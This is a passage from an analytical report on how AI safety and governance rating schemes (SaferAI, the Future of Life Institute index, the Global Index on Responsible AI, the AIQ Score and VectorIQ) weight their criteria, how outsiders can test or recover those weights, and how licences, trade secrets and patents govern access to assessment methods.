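This holds when g is above about 19%. Below that, OpenAI leads. A weight under 19% would be quite ordinary, since a scheme with six equal groups instead of four would give governance 17%. Meta is ahead of Google DeepMind at equal weights but falls behind it once risk treatment counts for more than about 32%.

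These thresholds are approximate because the published scores are rounded to whole numbers. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that reasonable people could disagree on whether a framework addresses a criterion "partially" (25%) or "moderately" (50%). For a criterion of average weight, that choice changes the total by about 0.4 points, so three such choices could erase Anthropic's one-point lead without any change in the weights.

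Much of the ranking is less sensitive to the weights than this. The 12 companies form 66 pairs, and in 33 of them one company scores at least as high as the other on every dimension, so no choice of dimension weights can put the lower-scoring company ahead. Anthropic, for example, scores higher than G42 on all four dimensions. OpenAI does not, but G42 could overtake it only if governance carried more than 81% of the total weight.

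The published scores also let readers examine a conflict of interest. SaferAI, which discloses that it helped write G42's framework, ranked G42 third. G42 would stay third unless the weight of governance fell below about 14%, so the choice of dimension weights did little to help it. The assessors could still have scored G42 generously, which readers can check against the quotations and reasons.

The choice of evidence can affect a score more than any of these weights. AI Lab Watch, another rating of AI developers, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, while SaferAI put Meta slightly ahead. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to their narrower scope, since they read only the frameworks and gave no credit for safety research or the documents that accompany new models. Frameworks can also change after scoring. Anthropic's score is for a May 2025 version of its policy, which the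 company replaced in February 2026.

The order of SaferAI's two totals, 34 and 33, depends on how much weight governance gets. Readers could not have found this out if SaferAI had published only the totals. They also cannot test whether the weights change the order in a scheme that leaves weighting to reviewers' discretion, as the Future of Life Institute's index does.

### Testing the Global Index on Responsible AI

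Adeleke and colleagues tested their own ranking with a sensitivity analysis. The 2026 edition of the Global Index covers 135 countries and combines 38 indicators in three pillars: government policy on AI (weight 0.6), the engagement of civil society organisations (0.1), and enabling conditions such as the rule of law and cybersecurity (0.3).

The team assumes, as it did in the first edition, that government action is the main driver of responsible AI. It gives civil society a low weight partly because civil society influences policy only indirectly, and partly because the data on it are patchy and hard to compare. The team hopes to raise the weight as the data improve. Because the weight partly reflects data quality rather than importance, a government that used the weights to set priorities could easily conclude that civil society matters less than the team believes.

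The test compared the published ranking with 47 alternative models. Forty-two of them each combined one of seven ways of putting the indicators on a common scale, one of three sets of weights (the index's own, equal or random), and either an arithmetic or a geometric mean. The other five ranked countries by their positions on the indicators or pillars, ignoring how far apart the scores were.

Changing the scale moved countries the least. Changing the weights moved them more, especially when all three pillars counted equally, and switching to ranks generally moved them further still. Geometric averaging moved them the most, even with the softening described above, because many countries had zeros or very uneven scores. Leaving out any single indicator made little difference. The share of low-carbon energy had the largest effect, and omitting it moved all countries by a combined 34 places,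 or about a quarter of a place each.

The headline results leave out the most disruptive models. Considering only the linear ones, 32.6% of countries moved by at most five places and 65.2% by at most ten. More than a third therefore moved further than that. The published rank intervals come from 15 linear models with arithmetic means, and they omit each country's best and worst result:

| Country | Published rank | Interval |
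|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1 | 1–1 |
| United Kingdom | 7 | 6–11 |
| Latvia | 9 | 8–23 |
| United States | 27 | 21–33 |
| China | 42 | 40–72 |
| South Africa | 77 | 48–79 |
| Afghanistan | 134 | 133–134 |

Norway is first under all of these models, and ranks near the bottom are also stable, but ranks in the middle are much less certain. China's published rank is close to the best in its interval and South Africa's is close to the worst, so other reasonable choices could have put South Africa ahead of China. One possible explanation is that China does relatively well on government policy, the pillar with the largest weight, but the intervals alone cannot confirm this.

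Adeleke and colleagues conclude that the index is reliable and that the choice of method affects "a few countries", mostly in the middle of the ranking. That conclusion is generous, since more than a third of countries moved by over ten places in the test. They describe the test as part of an independent "pre-audit" but do not name the auditor. The pre-audit used an adapted version of a tool from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Daniela Benavente, one of the index's seven authors, also co-wrote the tool's user guide. Her expertise is an advantage, but readers cannot tell how independent the audit was.

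However, they can repeat much of it themselves. The index's public repository contains the survey data, the handbook for researchers, guidance on each indicator, the scripts that process outside data, the scoring script, and the scores at every level. Anyone who thinks civil society should have a weight of 30% can change the number and see which countries change rank.

### When weights hardly matter

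The owner of a scheme could argue that keeping its weights secret withholds little useful information. If organisations that do well on one criterion also do well on the others, any sensible set of weights will produce nearly the same ranking. Dawes gave good evidence for this in 1979, when he reported on an attempt to predict how professors at the University of Oregon would rate 111 graduate students in psychology, using test scores, earlier grades and the selectivity of the students' previous colleges. Predictions using regression weights had a correlation of 0.38 with the later ratings, compared with 0.48 for equal weights and 0.19 for the admissions committee's own judgement, though the last figure covers only 23 students. Regression weights partly fit chance patterns in a small sample, which equal weights avoid.

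*The Sentience Readiness Index* (Rost, 2026) rates how well 31 jurisdictions have prepared for the possibility that AI systems become sentient. Scores in all six categories rise and fall together, and replacing the chosen weights with equal ones gave a ranking that correlated at 0.995 with the original. Only one jurisdiction changed tier. Geometric averaging moved none by more than five places. Uncertainty in the scores themselves was a much bigger problem. Language models did the initial scoring, and repeated runs gave the Netherlands totals from 30.4 to 50.3. The close correlation between categories may partly reflect the scoring method, if a model's favorable overall assessment of a country tends to raise its scores in every category.

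Dawes's finding depends on conditions that a safety scheme may not meet. Experts must have picked good variables, and a higher score on each must predict a better outcome whatever the other scores are. Dawes could also check the predictions against the professors' ratings. He thought equal weights were still reasonable when there was no measured outcome to check against, but then nobody can show that they work.

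The criteria must also not pull against each other. McClelland (1978), in *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions*, worked out what happens when they do. Take two criteria with equal spreads and a correlation of ρ, and suppose the right weights are w and 1 − w. The correlation between the correctly weighted totals and the equally weighted ones is then

√[ ½(1 + ρ) ÷ (1 − 2(1 − ρ)w(1 − w)) ].

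If the right weights are 0.75 and 0.25, the formula gives these results:

| Correlation between the criteria | Correlation between the two sets of totals |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.96 |
| 0 | 0.89 |
| −0.5 | 0.76 |
| −0.93 | 0.36 |

McClelland argued that strongly negative correlations between criteria are typical of real decisions. A buyer can reject any option that is worse than another in every way without using a formula, and the options left are each better in some respects and worse in others. Among eight cars left after this step, quality and affordability had a correlation of −0.87. Similarly, an AI model that refuses more harmful requests may well refuse more harmless ones too, so an index that averages the two rates can depend heavily on their weights.

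SaferAI's table supports both sides of this argument. All four dimensions correlate positively across the 12 companies. If governance counts for 15% and the other dimensions share the rest, the new ranking has a correlation of 0.993 with the old one, which is almost no difference by the usual standard. But the one change is which company comes first. If a buyer removes every company that another equals or beats on all four dimensions, only Anthropic and OpenAI remain, and their order depends on the weights.

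A high correlation between the results of two weightings also doesn't guarantee that a company near a cut-off will keep its grade. Northgate's score of 66.2 is just above the 65 needed for a B. If governance counted for more than about 40% of the total instead of 30%, and the other two groups kept their relative proportions, Northgate would drop to a C. An insurer that covers only companies with a B or better would then turn it away, even if the ranking of all companies stayed the same.

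## What outsiders can reproduce when the method is withheld

An outsider who knows a scheme's scores but not its weights can sometimes work the weights out. Suppose the scheme owner publishes Northgate's and Eastmoor's scores for risk assessment, transparency and governance, along with their totals. The owner keeps the weights secret, but they must add up to 1, which gives three equations:

72w₁ + 64w₂ + 58w₃ = 66.2

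90w₁ + 95w₂ + 10w₃ = 67.0

w₁ + w₂ + w₃ = 1

The only weights that satisfy all three conditions are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, which are the real ones. If the owner rounds the totals to 66 and 67, the solution shifts only slightly, to about 0.48, 0.22 and 0.30. If the owner publishes only the grades, a B for each company, the weight for risk assessment could be anywhere from roughly 0.25 to 0.87.

With many companies, rounding and small errors mean that no single set of weights fits every total exactly. Analysts then use regression to find the weights that predict the published totals with the smallest sum of squared errors. To test the result, they estimate the weights from some of the companies and check how well those weights predict the totals of the rest.

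Regression cannot recover the weights of a scheme with many criteria and few companies. The Future of Life Institute's index has 37 indicators and nine companies. Suppose it gave each indicator a fixed weight and published every indicator score. Nine totals, plus the requirement that the weights add up to 1, would give ten equations for 37 unknowns. An analyst could choose 27 of the weights, within limits, and solve for the other ten, so countless sets of weights would reproduce all nine totals. A perfect fit would be no evidence that the analyst had found the right weights. The analyst could get a single answer by assuming, say, that the weights are as equal as possible, but that answer would depend mainly on the assumption.

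Adding more companies doesn't help if scores for whistleblowing and board oversight rise and fall together at every company, because the analyst can then estimate only their combined weight. Minimum scores and penalties require a more complicated model than a weighted sum. An analyst who has only the totals, without the criterion scores, cannot run the regression.

### Taking six sustainability ratings apart

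Researchers have tried this kind of estimation at scale with ESG ratings, which score companies on environmental, social and governance matters for investors. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) used six agencies' ratings of the 924 companies that all six had rated in 2014, along with the 709 indicators behind the ratings. The correlation between two agencies' ratings averaged 0.54, whereas credit ratings from different agencies correlate at 0.99.

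The researchers sorted the indicators into 64 categories, such as water, lobbying and labour practices, and averaged each agency's indicators within a category. Indicators that only one agency used became categories of their own. For each agency, a regression found the non-negative category weights that best predicted its ratings. The fitted rules accounted for 79% of the variation in ratings for the agency MSCI, the lowest share, and 99% for KLD, the highest. When the researchers held back a tenth of the companies and predicted their ratings from the rest, the range was 74% to 98%. MSCI was the hardest to predict, apparently because it weights categories differently in each industry. Within single industries, the fit was well above 90%.

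An owner who sells detailed scores on hundreds of companies can therefore do little to keep a simple weighting formula secret. But the estimates go out of date. The fit for MSCI fell to 68% with data from 2017, which the researchers take as a sign that the agency had changed its method. A rule can also predict ratings very well with weights that differ from the agency's, because many categories rise and fall together.

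The researchers then used the fitted rules to find out why the agencies disagreed. For each pair of agencies, they attributed disagreement to scope when it came from categories that only one of the two covered. To isolate measurement, they recalculated both ratings on the shared categories with the same weights, so that any difference had to come from how the agencies scored the same category. For example, one agency might judge labour practices by staff turnover and another by the number of court cases. The researchers attributed the remaining disagreement to weights.

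| Source of disagreement | Average share | Range across the 15 pairs of agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | 56% | 17% to 79% |
| Scope | 38% | 12% to 81% |
| Weights | 6% | −10% to 22% |

A negative share means that the difference in weights partly cancelled out the other differences.

Even if all six ESG agencies had adopted the same weights, their ratings would have been almost as far apart. If AI assessment schemes are similar, publishing the weights alone would leave most of the disagreement between them unexplained. To find out why two schemes disagree about Northgate, a relying party would usually need to know what each scheme covers and how it scores what it covers.

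The 6% figure probably understates the importance of weights, though. An agency that leaves out lobbying has in effect given it a weight of zero, so scope and weights both reflect a judgment about what matters. Together they account for 44%. The study also compares agencies, so it provides little evidence of how much weights matter within a single scheme. In SaferAI's ratings, whose weights are public, a modest change in the weight of governance is enough to put OpenAI ahead of Anthropic.

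Although ESG rating agencies disagree, Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) reject making them all use the same method, because that would fix an imperfect measure in place and remove the incentive to develop a better one.

### The Future of Life Institute's index

The Future of Life Institute's index does not weight its 37 indicators, so outsiders have no indicator weights to estimate. The indicators fall into six domains: risk assessment (6 indicators), current harms (9), safety frameworks (4), existential safety (4), governance and accountability (4), and information sharing (10). For the Summer 2026 edition, the institute collected evidence up to 3 June from company documents, benchmark results, news reports and a 35-question survey, which five of the nine companies answered. It arranged the evidence by company and indicator in grading sheets, which it publishes in full along with the survey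 replies. The sheets also quote parts of the EU's code of practice and of state laws in California, New York and Illinois, but only as background for the reviewers.

Seven outside experts then graded the companies, each only on domains within their expertise. A reviewer read the evidence on all the indicators in a domain and gave each company one letter grade for it. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades for each domain and then averaged the six domains. As with the clusters described earlier, equal weighting makes an indicator count for more when its domain has fewer indicators. If reviewers weighted every indicator within a domain equally, each one on existential safety would make up 4.2% of the total, and each one on information sharing 1.7%.

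The institute doesn't fix weights within a domain, so that reviewers can emphasise whatever they consider most critical. This might be useful in the current harms domain, where four of the nine indicators are benchmarks and equal weights would make benchmark results 44% of the grade. The reviewers thought that benchmarks were incomplete evidence, and serious incidents, such as deaths that families blame on chatbots, led them to mark down some companies with good benchmark results. A fixed formula could have allowed for this only if its designers had foreseen the problem.

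Discretion also makes it harder to treat companies alike, a tension the institute acknowledges. One example is military use of AI, another indicator of current harms. Between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all dropped their bans on military use, but the reviewers explicitly weighed military work only for Anthropic. They may have considered it for the others too, but written justifications were optional, so readers cannot tell.

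Outsiders can partly recompute the scores from the published grades. On the institute's scale, a B is worth 3.0, a B− 2.7, a C+ 2.3, and so on down to 0 for an F. Anthropic's six domain letters average 2.55, but its published score is 2.66. OpenAI's letters average 2.10, and its published score is 2.28. All nine companies score higher than the average of their letters.

A suspicious reader might put this down to hidden domain weights, but rounding is a simpler explanation. The institute calls the values on its scale "grade boundaries", and it seems to give each average the highest letter whose boundary it reaches. Anthropic's overall score of 2.66 appears as a C+, although it is much closer to a B−, and xAI's 0.65 appears as an F because a D− starts at 0.7. If the institute treats domain averages in the same way, the letters always understate them. The highest overall score that a company's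 letters allow depends on the rounding rule:

| Company | Average of letters | Highest possible score if letters are rounded to the nearest | Highest possible score if letters are rounded down | Published score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.55 | 2.73 | 2.90 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 | 2.45 | 2.28 |
| Meta | 1.05 | 1.26 | 1.47 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | 0.57 | 0.82 | 1.07 | 0.88 |

Rounding down is consistent with all nine companies' scores, but rounding to the nearest letter cannot produce the scores of Meta and Z.ai. This check is loose, since slightly unequal domain weights would also fit. The institute could settle the matter by publishing the domain averages to two decimal places.

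Small differences in these averages can change a company's headline grade. OpenAI's 2.28 is 0.02 short of a C+, and the institute's report lists it as a C in the results table and a C+ in the text. The table presents the C as a fall from the previous edition. Even if all seven reviewers graded a domain, a full-letter increase from one of them would have added 0.024 to OpenAI's total, about enough to prevent the fall. The institute had also changed the scheme since the previous edition, adding two indicators under current harms and a panel member, so the trend does not depend on OpenAI's conduct alone.

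### Scoring the same evidence again

Because the grading sheets are public, another panel could grade the nine companies from the same evidence. But if the new panel gave Anthropic a D for governance instead of a B, nobody could tell whether its members had read the evidence differently or given more weight to other indicators. Outsiders also cannot tell how far the original seven reviewers agreed, because the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. A C+ could mean that everyone gave a C+, or that two reviewers gave a B and one gave a D. The published comments suggest at least some disagreement. On governance at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some reviewers found little to evaluate, while others noted the absence of reports of retaliation against whistleblowers.

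Few AI schemes seem to report how often their assessors agree. One exception is the study of White House commitments, whose two scorers agreed on about three quarters of the scores. In a larger sample of ESG ratings, Berg and colleagues measured agreement between the six agencies with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles Cohen's kappa but works for any number of raters. They got 0.55. Researchers usually want at least 0.8 and treat 0.667 as the minimum for tentative conclusions.

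The agencies used different methods, so this figure doesn't isolate the assessors' judgement. But the agencies also disagreed on matters that should need little judgement. Their scores for whether a company's chair and chief executive are different people, which is a matter of public record, correlated at only 0.59. For membership of the UN Global Compact, which anyone can look up, the correlation was 0.92.

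Some of the disagreement followed a pattern known as the "rater effect", or halo effect. A company that scored high with an agency in one category was more likely to score high with the same agency in the others, even after the researchers allowed for the company and the category. This effect explained 15% of the variation in category scores. The same could happen in an AI scheme if an assessor who admires Northgate's testing grades its whistleblowing policy more generously as a result. Researchers could test for this with the individual assessors' grades in each domain, but not with averages.

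Language models make rescoring much cheaper, and legislators and analysts already use commercial models to score AI bills. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) warns that the results vary with the prompt and the model. It presents a scoring tool with a published rubric for five policy goals, including national security and competition, and uses the tool as a benchmark for commercial models. A model that matches the benchmark scores a bill as the rubric's designers would, which helps consistency but does not prove that their interpretation is correct. The tool measures how strongly a bill emphasises each goal, not how well the bill would work.

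A rubric can at least include warnings to a model scorer about common mistakes. In *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt*, Simons and Broniatowski (2026) had GPT-5.5 play four roles at a lender, from senior executive to system owner, and apply NIST's risk management framework to problems with AI lending tools. A language model then scored the 120 answers from 0 to 2 on each of several qualities. It was instructed to require specific evidence for full marks and not to reward length, polish or confidence. The study had five different answers for each combination of role, tool and problem, so any spread in their scores could come from the answers or from an inconsistent scorer. To separate the two, researchers would have to submit the same answer to the scorer several times.

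The Netherlands' total in Rost's index of readiness for AI sentience varied between repeated runs by enough to turn a D into a C on Northgate's scale. An owner can reduce such variation by averaging many runs, and can let outsiders repeat them by publishing the prompts, the model version and the settings. If the owner withholds the prompts, an outsider who gets a different score can't tell whether the model is inconsistent or the instructions were different.

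### Scores that change after publication

Owners sometimes rewrite old scores, which makes it hard for an outsider to check what a relying party saw at the time. Refinitiv, one of the six ESG agencies, introduced a new method in April 2020 and also applied it to past years. Berg, Fabisik and Sautner (2021), in *Is History Repeating Itself?*, compared two versions of the scores for 2011 to 2017, one downloaded in September 2018 and the other from September 2020. The median score was 18% lower in the newer version, and only 70% of the entries in the top tenth were the same.

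Refinitiv had announced this change but described the new method only in general terms. It did not announce the changes that the researchers found the following year. Between 9 February and 23 March 2021, 86% of the historical scores changed, mostly by smaller amounts, while the underlying data changed for only 6% of companies. The researchers conclude that most of the changes came from the way Refinitiv combined the data, which outsiders find harder to verify than the data themselves. Some of these changes may have a less suspicious explanation. Refinitiv's scores are percentile ranks within an industry or country, so correcting one company's data can also change its competitors' scores.

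The ratings looked more useful to investors after they were rewritten following the introduction of the new method. In the original data, companies with better environmental and social scores did not later earn noticeably higher stock returns. In the rewritten data, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with annual returns 0.94 percentage points higher. An investor who tested a strategy on the rewritten scores would have seen a profit that nobody could have made with the scores available at the time.

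Berg and colleagues suspect a commercial motive, since investors prefer ratings that predict returns. They found that companies whose shares had done well in a given year tended to get higher environmental and social scores for that year in the rewritten data. This fits their suspicion but doesn't prove it. The new method gave some unreported information a zero instead of a middling score, so it would also have favoured successful companies if they tended to disclose more.

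In March 2020 Refinitiv told customers that it would stop changing scores after about three years. The researchers needed the old copies they had kept to show that it was still changing them. In January 2021, possibly in response to an earlier version of their paper, Refinitiv began selling a separate subscription to the scores as they stood on past dates. Freezing each version at publication would have prevented the problem. The Future of Life Institute comes close to this by issuing each edition of its index as a separate dated report, so readers can still look up how it assessed a company in December 2025.

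### False data behind an open formula

U.S. News & World Report ranks American universities with a formula whose main weights it publishes. A survey of university leaders counts for 20%, and numerical data that the universities collect make up the rest. Columbia University rose from 18th place in 1988 to a tie for second in the 2022 edition. In *An Investigation of the Facts Behind Columbia's U.S. News Ranking* (2022), Michael Thaddeus, a mathematics professor at Columbia, compared the university's figures with other records:

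| Measure | Weight in the ranking | Figure Columbia gave U.S. News | Thaddeus's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes with fewer than 20 students | Part of 8% | 82.5% | 62.7% to 66.9% |
| Classes with 50 or more students | Part of 8% | 8.9% | 10.6% to 12.4% |
| Full-time faculty with the highest degree in their field | 3% | 100% | At most 96% |
| Faculty who work full-time | 1% | 96.5% | 74.1% |

Thaddeus checked the class sizes using Columbia's online directory, which lists the enrolment of every class. The official definition counts only classes with at least one undergraduate, and the directory doesn't identify these. Thaddeus therefore calculated each percentage twice, once assuming that none of the 939 advanced classes in question had undergraduates and once assuming that all of them did. The true figure had to lie in between, and neither extreme came near 82.5%. The last row of the table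 was easier to check. Columbia had told U.S. News it had 173 part-time faculty outside medicine, but had told the government it had 1,662.

Thaddeus could find the problems in Columbia's data because U.S. News had published the figures, the rules for calculating them were public, and he had independent records to compare them with. The published weights helped him judge how much each figure mattered, but he could not have found the problems from the weights alone.

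U.S. News divides classes into five size bands but does not disclose how much each band counts in its formula, perhaps to discourage gaming, and it publishes the share of classes in only two of the bands. Thaddeus could show that Columbia's figures were implausible, but he therefore could not calculate exactly how many points they had earned the university.

Columbia's provost, Mary Boyce, responded by announcing a review of the data and said in *Provost Mary Boyce's Statement Regarding U.S. News and World Report's Undergraduate Survey* that the university would not submit data that year. Columbia later admitted that it had supplied faulty figures, and U.S. News moved it down to 18th place, according to The Hill's *The scandal facing college ranking lists, explained*. Thaddeus considered the new rank no more meaningful than the old one. In Fortune's *Columbia University ranking scandal raises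 questions over sky-high value of Ivy League* (2022), he calls it "ridiculous" to conclude that Columbia is worse than Cornell but better than Berkeley.

AI schemes also depend heavily on what companies say about themselves. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot independently verify companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are truthful. But it publishes the survey replies under each company's name, so an employee or journalist who knows better can challenge them. If a scheme published only Northgate's B, outsiders would not know that the company had claimed an outside review and would have no reason to ask the accounting firm whether it had taken place.

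## Licences, trade secrets and patents on assessment methods

It is usually legal for an outsider to work out Northgate's weights from its published scores, even if the scheme's owner calls the weights proprietary. "Proprietary" can refer to a copyright, a trade secret, a patent or a trademark, and each covers a different part of the method.

### What each right covers

Copyright protects the wording of criteria and guidance but not the method they describe. Section 102(b) of the US Copyright Act excludes any procedure, system or method of operation. The rule goes back to *Baker v. Selden* (1879), in which the Supreme Court held that copyright in a book explaining a new way of keeping accounts gave nobody a monopoly on the accounting method. The TRIPS agreement, a trade treaty that binds the EU and its members, likewise excludes methods of operation and mathematical concepts as such. The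 EU's Court of Justice applied the same distinction to software in *SAS Institute v World Programming* (2012). Northgate's rater can therefore stop a rival from copying its five-rung audit scale word for word, but not from asking the same question in other words and weighting the answer at 12% of the total.

Whether copyright protects a grouping of criteria is harder to decide. In 1997 a federal appeals court ruled that the American Dental Association's code, which numbers and groups dental procedures, was original enough for copyright. The court added that dentists remained free to use the code in their work. By the same reasoning, a company could score itself under a scheme's headings, but a rival assessor that republished the whole hierarchy of domains and criteria would take a legal risk.

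In the EU, a critic who copies a large table of scores also has to consider the database right, which has no equivalent in US law. Under a 1996 directive, anyone who invests substantially in collecting, checking or presenting data can, for 15 years, stop others from extracting a substantial part of it. But in a 2004 case about horse-racing fixtures, the Court of Justice held that money spent on creating data does not count. A scheme owner creates its scores, so the right may not cover them, though it could cover the evidence the owner gathered.

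The main laws on trade secrets are the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 and an EU directive of the same year. Their tests are similar: the information must be secret, it must have commercial value because it is secret, and the owner must have taken reasonable steps to protect it. Protection ends when the information becomes public. Both laws allow independent discovery and, in general, reverse engineering, so the analyst who solved three equations for Northgate's weights could publish them. A client whose contract forbids reverse-engineering the score may have less freedom to do so. A former assessor who leaked the weights would normally be liable, although the EU directive makes an exception for people who reveal wrongdoing in the public interest.

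A patent gives its holder the right to stop others from using a method, even those who thought of it independently. In return, the holder must explain the invention well enough for a skilled person to carry it out. Section 112 of the US Patent Act and Article 83 of the European Patent Convention both require this. Patent offices normally publish applications 18 months after the first filing, but an applicant seeking protection only in the US can ask to keep the application unpublished until a patent is granted.

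Scoring methods are also difficult to patent. In *Alice v. CLS Bank* (2014), the US Supreme Court held that running an abstract idea on an ordinary computer does not make it patentable, and Article 52 of the European Patent Convention excludes mathematical methods and business schemes as such. "Patent pending" means only that someone has filed an application, and the applicant cannot yet stop others from using the method. Even a granted patent may not reveal the weights in use, because the holder can describe a way of weighting by industry, give a few examples and keep the full table secret.

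A trademark controls the use of a name. Anyone may build a score with the same arithmetic as the AIQ Score, but they may not sell it as an AIQ Score. Critics may still use the name to refer to the score. The US Lanham Act and the EU's 2017 trademark regulation also provide for certification marks, which show that a product or service meets the mark owner's standard. These marks require some disclosure. A US applicant must file the certification standards, and an EU applicant must file rules stating which characteristics the mark certifies and how the owner tests for them. Owners may not sell the goods or services they certify. An ordinary trademark carries none of these duties, and in the US a company can put ™ after a name without registering it.

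### What a licence lets a critic do

Owners use licences to permit some of what these rights would otherwise let them forbid. The usual terms leave a critic in very different positions:

| Terms | Read the criteria | Apply them | Publish results | Publish the criteria with new weights | Sell assessments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public domain (CC0) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Creative Commons, credit required | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
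| Creative Commons, no derivatives | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Creative Commons, non-commercial and no derivatives | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | With a separate licence |
| Paid standard | After buying a copy | Yes | Yes, without copying the text | No | Yes |
| Programme with licensed assessors | After accepting a licence | To one's own organisation | Not as a certification | No | With the owner's authorisation |
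| Secret method | No | No | Estimates only | No | No |

The evaluation non-profit METR put its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers' safety policies, in the public domain. The owner of an assessment scheme could easily turn it into scoring criteria. For example, the template sets a threshold for dangerous hacking ability at the point where a model succeeds half the time on problems that take a typical human expert eight hours. A scheme owner could copy this as a criterion, change eight hours to 80 and sell the weaker version without asking METR.

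A no-derivatives licence, such as the one the Secure Controls Framework uses, prevents this, but it also prevents improvements. Someone who thinks a link between a law and a control should have a strength of 6 instead of 7 can say so publicly but cannot circulate a corrected copy of the spreadsheet. The restriction applies to the text and its arrangement, so a critic could probably still publish a ranking recalculated with different weights and refer readers to the original for the criteria.

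Anyone can buy a copy of ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI. ISO does not certify organisations itself, so many firms compete to audit against the standard. But a customer who wants to know what a supplier's certificate covers has to buy the standard.

Programmes with licensed assessors control who applies the criteria as well as who copies them. HITRUST's security framework began in American health care and now includes an AI certification. Organisations can use the framework internally under a licence, but only HITRUST's authorised assessor firms can submit work for certification, and HITRUST reviews that work before issuing a certificate. IEEE, the engineers' association, authorises the assessors for CertifAIEd, which examines AI systems for transparency, accountability, bias and privacy. ForHumanity, a non-profit that writes audit criteria for AI, trains auditors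 and has released criteria under a non-commercial, no-derivatives licence.

A scheme's owner can control who may claim certification without keeping the scoring secret. HITRUST publishes its scoring rubric, so an organisation can estimate its own result before paying an assessor, but it cannot call itself certified on the basis of that estimate.

### The AIQ Score

Chase Malackowski, who developed the AIQ Score, made the promise of "no black box". Malackowski also told Shashoua that all ratings are reproducible, so anyone using the same model could grade a company on the systems it had two years earlier and should get the same rating.

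Part of the method is public. James Malackowski, Chase's father and the company's co-founder and chairman, wrote an article for company boards with Hudson and Womack, two colleagues from an advisory firm. They give the weights of the score's five dimensions: governance and accountability 30%, technical robustness 25%, strategic alignment 20%, responsible AI and compliance 15%, and adaptability and education 10%. They also name six bands on the scale from 0 to 200 and give the score at which an organisation may qualify for certification, which is 115. Anyone could check a client's total score if the client shared its five dimension scores.

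The article describes the 250 data points under the dimensions as "proprietary" and gives only a few examples, such as "audit cadence" and "retraining frequency". The scoring guidance is not public either. According to Shashoua, each dimension has 50 data points. If they count equally within a dimension, each governance data point adds 1.2 points to the 200-point scale and each adaptability data point adds 0.4. A company five points short of certification could then close the gap by earning five more governance data points or 13 more adaptability data points. Outsiders cannot tell whether the data points count equally or which are easy to earn.

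The scale is also unclear. Shashoua reports that it resembles an IQ scale with a mean of 100. Designers of IQ tests adjust the results so that the population's mean is 100, and if AIQA does the same, a company's score can fall because other companies improve. But Malackowski and colleagues define the bands in absolute terms, with scores below 40 indicating "minimal formal AI governance", for instance. If the score were a sum of earned points, its mean would depend on how the companies performed. Neither Shashoua nor Malackowski and colleagues explain how the score can have both a fixed mean and fixed band descriptions.

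AIQA reviews its weights each year and may adjust them by sector, but it may well be able to reproduce its own ratings if it keeps every version of the method. Malackowski and colleagues add that scores are tested for agreement between raters, but they give no results. An outsider would need the data points, the guidance and the client's documents to repeat a rating, so the ratings are "reproducible" only by the company.

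In May 2026 AIQA issued the Chicago Principles for Independent AI Assurance, under which assurance should be independent, measurable, auditable, comparable, continuously updated and accountable. James Malackowski said that anyone relying on a rating should judge any provider by these principles, so they apply to AIQA too. AIQA's score is clearly measurable, but it is harder to call it auditable while the data points are private. Comparability is also limited, since Chase Malackowski says that AIQA does not compare a healthcare provider with an insurer. Yet the company plans a stock index of 100 American companies chosen partly by their scores, which would presumably require ranking companies from different industries together.

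Some of the confidentiality protects clients. AIQA says that it can assess a company without exposing model details or training data to outside evaluators. This makes the process easier to accept but may mean that less can be verified. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which proposes four levels of assurance for the developers of the most advanced models, agrees that many safety details are legitimately confidential. It recommends giving auditors "deep, secure access" to them. The AIQ Score mostly concerns companies that use AI, where board minutes may matter more than model details. A client's need for confidentiality does not justify hiding the questions that AIQA asks every client.

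### VectorIQ

CoverVector, a firm that helps companies obtain insurance for AI risks, makes no promise of openness. CoverVector's *VectorIQ* calls the score's method "proprietary and patent pending" and adds that what matters publicly is that the output is structured and defensible. Elsewhere, however, CoverVector publishes the formula:

NetRisk = Harm × (1 + ExposureLoad) × (1 − ControlCredit) + AdjusterLoad

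Harm covers seven dimensions, including discrimination and physical safety. ExposureLoad reflects factors such as the number of AI decisions and how autonomous the system is. ControlCredit gives credit for safeguards such as human oversight. AdjusterLoad accounts for claims that would be expensive to settle, for example because nobody can explain what the AI did. CoverVector then converts the result to a scale from 0 to 100, where a higher score means less risk.

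The formula alone tells a client something useful. Suppose a company has a harm score of 40, an exposure load of 0.5, a control credit of 0.6 and an adjuster load of 5. Its net risk is

40 × 1.5 × 0.4 + 5 = 29.

Better oversight that raises the control credit to 0.7 would reduce this to 23. For an otherwise identical company with a harm score of 80, the same improvement would reduce net risk from 53 to 41, a drop twice as large. Controls therefore reduce net risk most where the potential for harm is greatest, which a simple weighted sum would not capture.

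The company has not published the numbers used in the formula, including the weights, which vary by industry, or the rule that converts answers on a 0-to-5 scale into the four inputs. CoverVector says that controls can never eliminate risk. For that to be true in the formula, ControlCredit must be capped below 1, because a value of 1 would remove the harm term. The level of the cap could matter a great deal to a hospital with excellent controls and dangerous uses of AI.

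CoverVector also calls the score "actuarial-grade", though its descriptions of the method cite no claims data. It advertises a four-minute assessment covering 23 topics, or about ten seconds per topic. The full service supplements the answers with documents and independent verification where available, so an underwriter would want to know whether a score came from the short assessment or the full service.

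The slogans of the two companies are a poor guide to what they disclose. AIQA promises transparency and publishes the top-level weights without most of the criteria, while CoverVector stresses ownership and publishes its formula without the weights. The main non-profit schemes publish much more:

| Scheme | Criteria | Weights | Evidence | Can an outsider recompute the total? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
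| AIQ Score | Examples from 250 data points | Five dimensions only | Private | Only from a client's dimension scores |
| VectorIQ | 23 topics | None | Goes to the client and underwriter | No |
| SaferAI's ratings | All 65 | All | Quotations and reasons for every score | Yes |
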